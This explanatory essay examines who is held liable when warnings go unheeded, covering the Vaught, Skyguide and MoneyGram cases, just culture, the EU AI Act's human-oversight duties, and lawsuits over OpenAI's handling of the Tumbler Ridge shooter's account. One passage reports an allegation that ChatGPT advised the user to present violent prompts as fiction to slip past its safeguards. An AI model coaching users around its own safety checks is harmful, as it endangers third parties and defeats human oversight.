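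The directive applies easily to an alert that never sounded. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm and it fails to do so, a court must consider that failure when deciding whether the product was defective. A claim is harder to make when the alert sounded and nobody responded, because the software did give a warning. The patient could argue that it produced so many false alerts that no ward could have answered them all, but it is unclear whether courts will accept this as a defect. If they do, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming a nurse who also failed to act, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.

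The directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Patco. It also does not make a hospital liable merely for using defective software. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. A patient who blames the hospital for an ignored alert will therefore rely mainly on national law, and will usually have to prove that the hospital or its staff were at fault.

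## When is an individual punished, and when the organisation?

When someone fails to act on a warning, regulators and civil courts usually make the organisation pay, because it chose the software, the staffing and the thresholds. An authority is more likely to punish an individual if it can trace serious harm to that person's decision. Having little power to change the system may not protect them. Of the people in the three cases below, the nurse had the least such power, and she faced up to twelve years in prison.

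| | RaDonda Vaught, 2022 | Skyguide staff, 2007 | Thomas Haider, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Hospital nurse | Three managers and a project manager in air traffic control | Chief compliance officer of a money-transfer company |
| What the authority had to prove | A gross departure from ordinary care that caused a death | Carelessness that caused the deaths | A wilful violation, which includes reckless disregard |
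| Personal penalty | Three years' probation and loss of her licence | One-year suspended sentences for the managers, a fine for the project manager | $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar work |
| Penalty for the organisation | None | No criminal penalty | $100 million |

### The nurse who overrode the medicine cabinet

On 26 December 2017, a colleague asked Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, to give the sedative Versed to Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet, but it searched by generic name, and Versed's generic name is midazolam. She then used the override function, which unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first result. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died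 the next day.

Vaught had several warnings. A red box on the cabinet's screen stated that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial's cap was labelled "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vecuronium is a powder and Versed is a liquid, so she had to read the mixing instructions on the vial, but she did not check the drug's name. After the injection, she left Murphey unmonitored.

The cap was a much better warning than the box. A nurse who overrode the cabinet for a bag of saline would presumably have seen the same box, so it gave little information about this drug.

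Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and relied heavily on the override, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. Justia's *2018 Tennessee Code* defines a reckless person as one who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it. A person is criminally negligent if they ought to have been aware of the risk and their failure to notice it was a "gross deviation" from ordinary care. The Tennessee Bar Association's TBA Law Blog stresses that criminal negligence requires considerably more than the negligence needed for a civil claim.

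*Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (KFF Health News, 2022) reports that the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. Her lawyer had argued that she could not have consciously disregarded the warning signs if she believed she had the right drug. Overriding a warning does not prove that the operator understood the danger, and the verdict fits the lawyer's argument, although the jury gave no reasons.

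Vanderbilt had more power to prevent the error than Vaught did. It set the list of drugs that nurses could take by override, and it removed vecuronium from that list after Murphey's death. It had also not yet installed barcode scanners in the radiology department, where Vaught gave the injection. Scanning the vial could have exposed the mistake. But the hospital had some reason to allow overrides. It left a similar paralysing drug on the list because doctors may need it within moments to insert a breathing tube.

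Vaught told the state nursing board that a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets, so "overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day". A former colleague also testified about delays, but the hospital's medication safety officer said the technical problems had ended weeks before the error.

An investigator testified that Tennessee's health department thought Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not discipline the hospital, because its lawyer believed this required proof of gross negligence. Federal officials put the hospital's Medicare payments at risk but let them continue after accepting a corrective plan, according to NewsChannel 5's *Vandy patient dies after nurse gives lethal dose of wrong drug*.

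Vaught told the doctors about her mistake the same day. Vanderbilt did not report it to regulators as the law required, and they learned of it months later from an anonymous tip. Vaught was convicted of a crime, but Vanderbilt paid no fine.

### The managers who left one controller on duty

On the night of the Überlingen collision, Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, had two controllers on shift in Zurich, but one was on a break. Germany's accident investigators found that maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the remaining controller's screen. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe got their own alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but maintenance had also disrupted the telephone lines.

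None of these alerts reached Skyguide's managers. The case against them was that Skyguide had long tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested, even though one person would then have to notice and answer every alert.

In September 2007, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four employees of negligent homicide. Three managers received one-year suspended sentences, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). The fourth employee, a project manager, had to pay 13,500 Swiss francs. The Independent reported that the court acquitted four others, including the controller on his break.

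The managers said they had no reason to think the practice was dangerous, and largely blamed the controller who had stayed at his desk. The judge ruled that banning the break would have prevented the accident and that all three "had the authority to ensure that two air controllers were present" (Reuters, 2007). The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* reports that he also rejected the excuse that somebody else could have prevented the disaster.

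Swiss prosecutors had an easier standard to meet than those in Tennessee. They had to prove that the managers had failed to take the care their position required and that this had caused the deaths, but they did not have to prove that the failure was gross. They could not prosecute the company, because Switzerland did not introduce criminal liability for companies until 2003.

A Swiss federal court acquitted six former managers of the airline Crossair over an accident that killed 24 people. Swissinfo's *Managers acquitted in Crossair trial* reports that the court found no basis for the claim that they had encouraged pilots to flout safety rules. In the Skyguide case, by contrast, prosecutors could point to a specific practice that the managers had the power to stop.

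### The compliance chief who had the spreadsheets

Thomas Haider ran the fraud and anti-money-laundering departments at MoneyGram, whose customers send cash through thousands of local outlets. Fraudsters were telling victims, many of them elderly, that they had won a lottery and had to pay taxes on the prize in advance through MoneyGram.

In April 2007, the fraud department gave Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets and recommended closing some of them. The 49 outlets accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud involving money sent to Canada over six months, according to *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Four of them, all run by the same man, were the subject of 150 fraud reports, or about one every five days for each outlet.

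These warnings came from staff, not directly from an automated system, but they were better than most alerts because the staff had named the outlets, added up the evidence and recommended a response. Haider also had months to act, while Vaught made her error within minutes.

Haider admitted that he had the final authority to close outlets but left most of the 49 open after the sales department objected. He had also organised the company so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did not receive the fraud department's totals. An analyst could therefore miss a suspicious outlet through no fault of their own.

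FinCEN (2014) originally imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, who argued that the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme fell on the company alone. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Haider* (2016), a federal court in Minnesota rejected this argument because the law allows penalties against officers and employees who wilfully violate it. The court did not calculate a penalty, but at $25,000 a day for the 190 days in question, the programme failures alone could have cost Haider $4.75 million.

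He settled for $250,000 in 2017, so no court decided whether his conduct was wilful. MoneyGram had already agreed to forfeit $100 million in 2012. This is the only one of the three cases in which the authorities penalised both the decision-maker and the organisation that benefited.

### What does just culture protect?

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines just culture in aviation as a policy of not punishing staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". The policy does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Under this definition, a trainee may be excused for a mistake that an experienced controller would have to answer for.

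Under Article 16 of the European Union (2014) text, a reporter who seriously disregarded an obvious risk loses protection only if they also profoundly failed to take the care their profession plainly requires, and this caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety. A reporter therefore does not lose protection because of a terrible outcome alone.

The protection covers official proceedings as well as discipline at work. Governments must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it. But this rule does not override national criminal law, and it gives little protection after a collision that is already widely known.

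People can still disagree about what counts as "gross negligence". *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University, concludes that Europe is unlikely to agree on where acceptable behaviour ends. Employers therefore need their own procedure for deciding this. Principles for just culture published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) call on organisations to define that procedure in advance and specify who takes part.

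One common tool is the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise. The employer asks whether someone with similar training and experience would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual makes little sense, because a replacement would be just as likely to make the error. Ideally, the employer asks several colleagues without telling them how the case ended, so that hindsight does not influence them.

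The test works better when applied to each decision than to the whole event. If overrides were as common at Vanderbilt as Vaught testified, many of her colleagues would also have used one. Fewer would have prepared a drug without reading its name, and fewer still would have ignored the warning on the cap. Under the test, then, Vaught could probably be excused for the override, which prosecutors relied on heavily, but not for failing to check the vial.

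The test works poorly for Skyguide. Another manager might well have tolerated the night breaks too, because the practice was long established. A bad habit can pass the test because everyone shares it, so passing should not excuse people whose job is to notice and change such habits. Haider would struggle to pass even a generous version, since his own fraud department had recommended closing outlets that he left open.

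### Does protection increase reporting?

Reporting in European aviation grew after the regulation took effect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) counts just over 200,000 new reports in the EU's central database in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of about 45%. But the regulation also extended reporting duties to more organisations, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from protecting staff. The Commission also found difficulties in applying the just culture provisions.

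The change was larger in Denmark, where a 2001 law protected air traffic controllers who reported their errors. Controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, compared with about 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, a safety manager at the country's air traffic control company. An increase that large is hard to explain by chance or extra traffic. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may not account for all of the increase.

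There is less evidence on whether prosecution reduces reporting. According to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, Dutch air traffic controllers filed about half as many incident reports after prosecutors charged some of their colleagues over a near miss at Amsterdam's airport. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and fewer incidents could explain part of the drop, though it would be surprising if incidents had halved.

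After Vaught's conviction, the American Nurses Association warned of a "dangerous precedent" that would discourage honest reporting. ECRI's *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* similarly predicts that prosecutions will lead people to hide errors. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but the fear is reasonable because prosecutors played the jury a recording of Vaught admitting her error to investigators.

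Prosecution may also change how people respond to alerts. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse, said she would no longer override a medication cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. If many nurses did the same, it would protect some patients from unsafe drugs but make others wait too long for urgent ones.

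Prosecution can seriously harm an individual even when it ends in acquittal. In March 2011, two airliners began taking off at the same time on crossing runways in Zurich, and one pilot braked in time. The controller, Fabian Hummel, describes what followed in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023). Prosecutors used the public accident investigation to charge him in 2014. One court acquitted him, a second convicted him, and Switzerland's highest court cleared the way for his acquittal in October 2019, more than eight years after the incident. Meanwhile, the airport and Skyguide had made 21 changes, such as adding a second controller at busy times. Those changes probably did more for safety than the trial, and they depended on people being frank about what had gone wrong.

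### Naming the accountable manager in advance

In a large organisation, every manager may be able to say that a failure was someone else's responsibility. Britain's senior managers regime is meant to prevent this by assigning responsibilities in advance. It began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must provide a written statement of that person's responsibilities. Larger firms must also map how these responsibilities fit together, which should reveal any gaps.

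If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they had taken those steps. A manager who warned the board about understaffing, asked for more people and recorded the refusal would have a good defence.

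In 2023, the PRA used the regime's conduct rules to fine Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not get into their accounts. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. The bank had paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much.

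Such penalties are rare, and Citigroup's regulators fined only the firm over its $444 billion order. The regime may still be useful mainly for preventing failures, because a manager named as responsible for trading controls has a personal reason to ask why London lacks a limit that New York has. This preventive effect is hard to measure.

Hospitals could adopt the same idea without the fines. If one named executive at Vanderbilt had been responsible for the list of drugs available by override, investigators could have asked that person why vecuronium was on it and what protected patients from a mix-up. But naming an executive would help little if that person had no budget for scanners and no power to change the list.

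### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She thinks operators can protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

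Vaught's case supports much of this argument. She did not design the search function or decide which drugs to put on the override list, and the authorities punished her far more severely than they punished the hospital. But she did not merely absorb blame for a machine, because she had full control over whether she read the vial and stayed with the patient.

In the Skyguide case, the court convicted managers and acquitted the controller who was on his break. Peter Nielsen, the controller who had handled the two aircraft, could not stand trial because a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision had killed him in 2004. The case may not be a counterexample, since we can't know whether prosecutors would have concentrated on Nielsen, as the managers' defence did, if he had lived.

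Haider's case fits Elish's argument badly. He was several steps away from the outlets, and he had the evidence, the authority and the time to close them. The analysts were nearest to the alerts, and nobody penalised them in this case. Haider's best complaint is that he was the only defendant in the suit, even though the sales department had resisted closing the outlets.

The usual reply to Elish is that people take less care if they face no personal consequences. A bank can treat a fine as a business expense that its shareholders pay, while the manager who ignored the warning may keep a bonus. The argument is persuasive in cases like that of Haider, who had to choose between angering the sales department and leaving fraudulent outlets open. The prospect of a personal penalty gives a compliance chief a reason to resist pressure from sales. It could also have led Skyguide's managers to question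 the night breaks, which they had years to do.

The reply is weaker for slips. Vaught believed she was holding Versed, so the threat of prison could not have made her reconsider giving vecuronium. It might have made her more careful about checking labels, and she told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted". But nurses already risk harming a patient, losing their licence and facing a lawsuit, so a remote chance of prosecution probably adds little deterrence.

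Prosecution also reaches very few people who take the same risk. Many nurses may skip a label check on a busy day, and nearly all will happen to be holding the right drug. A hospital that wants every label read would do better to install scanners, watch a sample of injections and correct anyone who skips the check, whether or not a patient comes to harm.

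## What is owed when an AI system or an AI company raises the alert?

From December 2027, EU law will require organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems to put competent people in charge of them, with the power to disregard or stop the system. It sets no deadline for those people to respond to an alert.

The law is much less settled when an AI company's software flags a user who may be planning violence. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people. A federal court in California has not yet decided whether the company had a duty to warn anyone.

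### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse output, and stop the systems safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

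Article 26 requires a system's deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". After a serious incident, such as a death, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authorities.

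These time limits apply to problems with the system itself. Neither Article sets a deadline for an overseer to respond to a single output, such as a sepsis alert, so the hospital still has to set one. The Act gives overseers the power to disregard an output but no specific duty to act on a correct one. It does more to address people trusting a system too much than people responding too late. Still, the word "support" might have helped the invented nurse, because a hospital that trained her but gave her no cover would struggle to show that it had supported her.

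None of these oversight duties applies yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed both them and the Act's logging rules to the same dates in 2027 and 2028. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Software that flags violent conversations for an AI company is probably not high-risk under the Act, so even the postponed duties would not specify when the company should call the police. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life. It is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting, and the law would not have covered a user in Canada.

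### What happened at OpenAI in June 2025?

OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The company banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

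The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

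The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had disagreed about what to do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, and management decided against it. Futurism notes that some of those employees had recommended a warning and that a company spokesperson did not dispute this.

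The victims' lawsuits go further, and OpenAI denies much of what they add:

| Question | Admitted or reported | Alleged in the lawsuits | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the review find? | Conversations about gun violence that broke OpenAI's rules | A credible threat to real people | No credible and imminent planning |
| Who wanted to tell the police? | Some of the staff involved | The Intelligence and Investigations team, whose recommendation leaders rejected twice | The case fell below the threshold |
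| Who decided not to? | Management | Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman took part |
| Why? | Unresolved | To protect the company's image and valuation | Neither was a factor |

The allegation about Lehane is weaker than it may sound. One complaint makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for a claim their client believes but cannot yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who says the investigators and the legal department report to him. OpenAI denied Altman's involvement in a court filing, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

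These denials rule out two people but don't identify who decided. If OpenAI kept a dated note of who made the decision and why, that note could settle most of this dispute.

The ban was a poor response to the danger, whoever chose it. It punished a breach of the company's rules but did nothing to make Van Rootselaar less dangerous, and it meant OpenAI could no longer see her conversations until she opened another account, which the company did not connect to her. A hospital that responded to a sepsis alert by disconnecting the monitor would make a similar mistake.

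### The lawsuits so far

Seven victims or their families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Another 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. The claims include negligence for failing to tell the police, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, as well as a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

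OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that it was in the United States that OpenAI decided not to report (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Because the province itself chose a California court, it is also harder to argue that the case must go to British Columbia for the province's sake.

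In early December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. The court will hear the motion on 11 February 2027, a year and a day after the attack.

In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal all of the ChatGPT conversations quoted in the court papers. She allowed narrower redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons, and postponed a decision on the complete logs. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) notes that she described as a central issue how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The ruling helps the public see the evidence but does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to act on the conversations.

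OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman has sued over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another procedural ruling, a federal judge refused to pause a third suit, over a murder-suicide, while similar cases went ahead in state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

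### Is an AI company like a therapist?

American law does not usually require one person to protect another from a third. A bystander who overhears a threat, for example, generally has no duty to report it. The main exceptions are for special relationships, and the best-known one comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

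Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him, found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

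California wrote the principle into a statute in 1985. Therapists there can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Twenty-nine states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat, and four have no such rule (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*).

OpenAI told the court that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has two good arguments. The first is that a therapist has professional training and gets to know a patient over time, while an OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. The second is that Poddar had a particular victim in mind, whereas OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

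California precedent supports the second argument. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. He killed a boy within a day. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened an identifiable person.

The plaintiffs can reply that they wanted a call to the police, who need much less information than a family would. The police can look for the person making the threat even if nobody knows the target. A warning to every parent in a neighbourhood might achieve little, but the same information could give an officer a reason to ask whether the user had access to guns. This is the better argument on policy grounds, but a court would have to stretch or distinguish *Thompson* to accept it.

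A different suit against OpenAI might fit *Tarasoff* better because, if the allegations are true, the company had the names of people it could have warned. A woman says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI failed to warn people named in his conversations. The company had previously deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

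The plaintiffs also say ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan, including by advising her to present violent prompts as fiction to get past its safeguards. This argument does not depend on comparing OpenAI to a therapist. A company whose product added to the danger is in a worse position than the bystander in the bar. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI answers that ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and urged her in more than 500 messages to get professional help.

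Those figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT aided the attack. But if many of the refusals concerned violence, the plaintiffs can ask why so many did not lead anyone to look at the second account.

### Would a call have prevented the attack?

Even if OpenAI had a duty and broke it, the plaintiffs must prove that a report would probably have prevented the killings. British Columbia alleges in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Canadian police force that serves Tumbler Ridge, "could have prevented the tragedy". But "could have" is weaker than "probably would have", the usual standard in a negligence claim.

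In *Tarasoff*, the doctors did tell the police, who met the patient and let him go. A call in June 2025 would have reached officers eight months before the attack. They might have found no grounds to detain Van Rootselaar or search her home, but they might also have found weapons or persuaded her family to lock them away. A trial could establish what the police already knew about her and what they normally do with such a report, and those facts may matter more than anything in OpenAI's policy.

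### How OpenAI's referral policy changed

OpenAI's earlier policy, described in *Helping people when they need it most*, was that the company "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is firmer, saying that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement". Trained staff review each flagged account and pass a small number of serious cases on for deeper investigation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify. The policy sets no time limit for any of these steps.

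The change to the criteria matters most, because someone planning an attack has little reason to give a chatbot all three details. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its software's thresholds.

O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Altman apologised in April for not having done so. Neither statement proves negligence. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault, since organisations might otherwise hesitate to make them.

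The letter, dated 26 February, says OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that some of the changes came before the attack. If the more flexible test was among them, OpenAI could have applied it to accounts it had already banned for violence. Merrill Lynch similarly went back through old alerts when it lowered its threshold for money-laundering alerts. A review would have taken OpenAI time, but people had already read these cases and considered them serious.

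Users may not easily learn that OpenAI can report them to the police. Its *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, lists warnings and account restrictions among its enforcement actions but does not mention the police.

Other companies' public statements give less detail on threats of violence. Anthropic lists warnings, suspensions and bans as possible responses when a user breaks its rules, and it has a process for emergency requests from the police. Answering a police request is much easier than deciding to make the first call, because the police have already judged the case to be urgent. A father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it before the son killed himself. Lior thinks repeated flags like these could support a duty to protect users from themselves, perhaps by alerting an emergency contact.

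### Which reports does the law already require?

American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025. Federal law also allows, but does not require, communications providers to disclose a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the statute containing this rule applies to ChatGPT.

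California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers failures such as losing control of a model, and risks of mass casualties, so one user's plan to attack a school would not normally count.

In Canada, the shooting led to calls for a new law. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a national threshold for when AI companies must report users, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that federal ministers told OpenAI in February to improve its safety measures quickly or face legislation. That same week, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in a planned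 law on harmful online content. The government also reconvened an expert panel on the subject that week, according to The Logic.

These are proposals, and OpenAI's commitments to Canada are voluntary. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR in September that there was still nothing close to a meaningful system of independent regulation.

### Should the law require a report?

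The case for a duty to report is that an AI company may be the only organisation that knows about a threat. Without that duty, the company has a reason to stay silent, because a report would bring it expense and embarrassment and most of the harm from silence would fall on strangers. But even therapists find it hard to predict violence, and a chatbot has far more users than a therapist has patients.

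Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning a serious attack. Software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would produce 45 true alerts and about 50,000 false ones. If the company sent them all to the police, fewer than one report in 1,000 would be true. If trained reviewers first dismissed 99% of the false alerts, along with 20% of the true ones, the company would report 36 dangerous users and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly one report in 15 would be true.

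Whether that is good enough depends on what the police do. Suppose a needless visit does a thousandth of the harm of an attack, and the police can prevent one in ten of the attacks reported to them. Reporting then does less harm than silence if more than about 1% of reports are true. The reviewed reports are well above that threshold, but the unreviewed ones are below it. If the police can prevent only one attack in 100, the threshold rises to about 9%, and even the reviewed reports fall short. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a law should require human review and that governments should prepare police to handle thousands of reports before requiring them.

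False reports can do harm. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, the victims' lawyers, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. The worry is reasonable, especially if the teenager was writing a violent story. But it is a better reason to choose the right officers and give them the context than to stay silent about a credible threat.

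Lior argues that a duty to warn would be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because users have weaker rights to confidentiality. This argument is doubtful because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and worst thoughts, and exposure hurts them no less when their legal right to confidentiality is weak. A user who fears a police visit may also stop asking for help. Lior accepts that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and let governments collect sensitive information, and therefore favours a narrow one.

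If a company's duty depends on what it knows, the company has a reason not to monitor. OpenAI is in court partly because its software flagged the account and people read the conversations. A company with no monitoring could say it knew nothing, as a pharmacy without allergy software might after the Illinois decision. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse, but a statute could address the problem more reliably by requiring reasonable monitoring as well as reports.

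Companies may keep looking for harmful material even when they must report what they find. The law on child abuse material requires them to report it but not to search for it, and Anthropic still scans uploads for known images. However, matching a known image is much easier than judging whether a teenager means what she writes. Large penalties for missed threats could also make AI companies report defensively, as banks do, so protection for honest decisions would matter whether or not the company reports.

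The wording of the trigger would matter most in a case like Tumbler Ridge. If the duty began only when a company concluded that a threat was credible, OpenAI could say that it never reached that conclusion. The *Tarasoff* test also covers what a therapist should have concluded, so a similar test for AI companies would let a court examine the conversations and the advice of the staff who read them. A law could also require a short signed explanation from anyone who rejects an investigator's recommendation to call the police. Few cases reach that stage, so this would add little paperwork.
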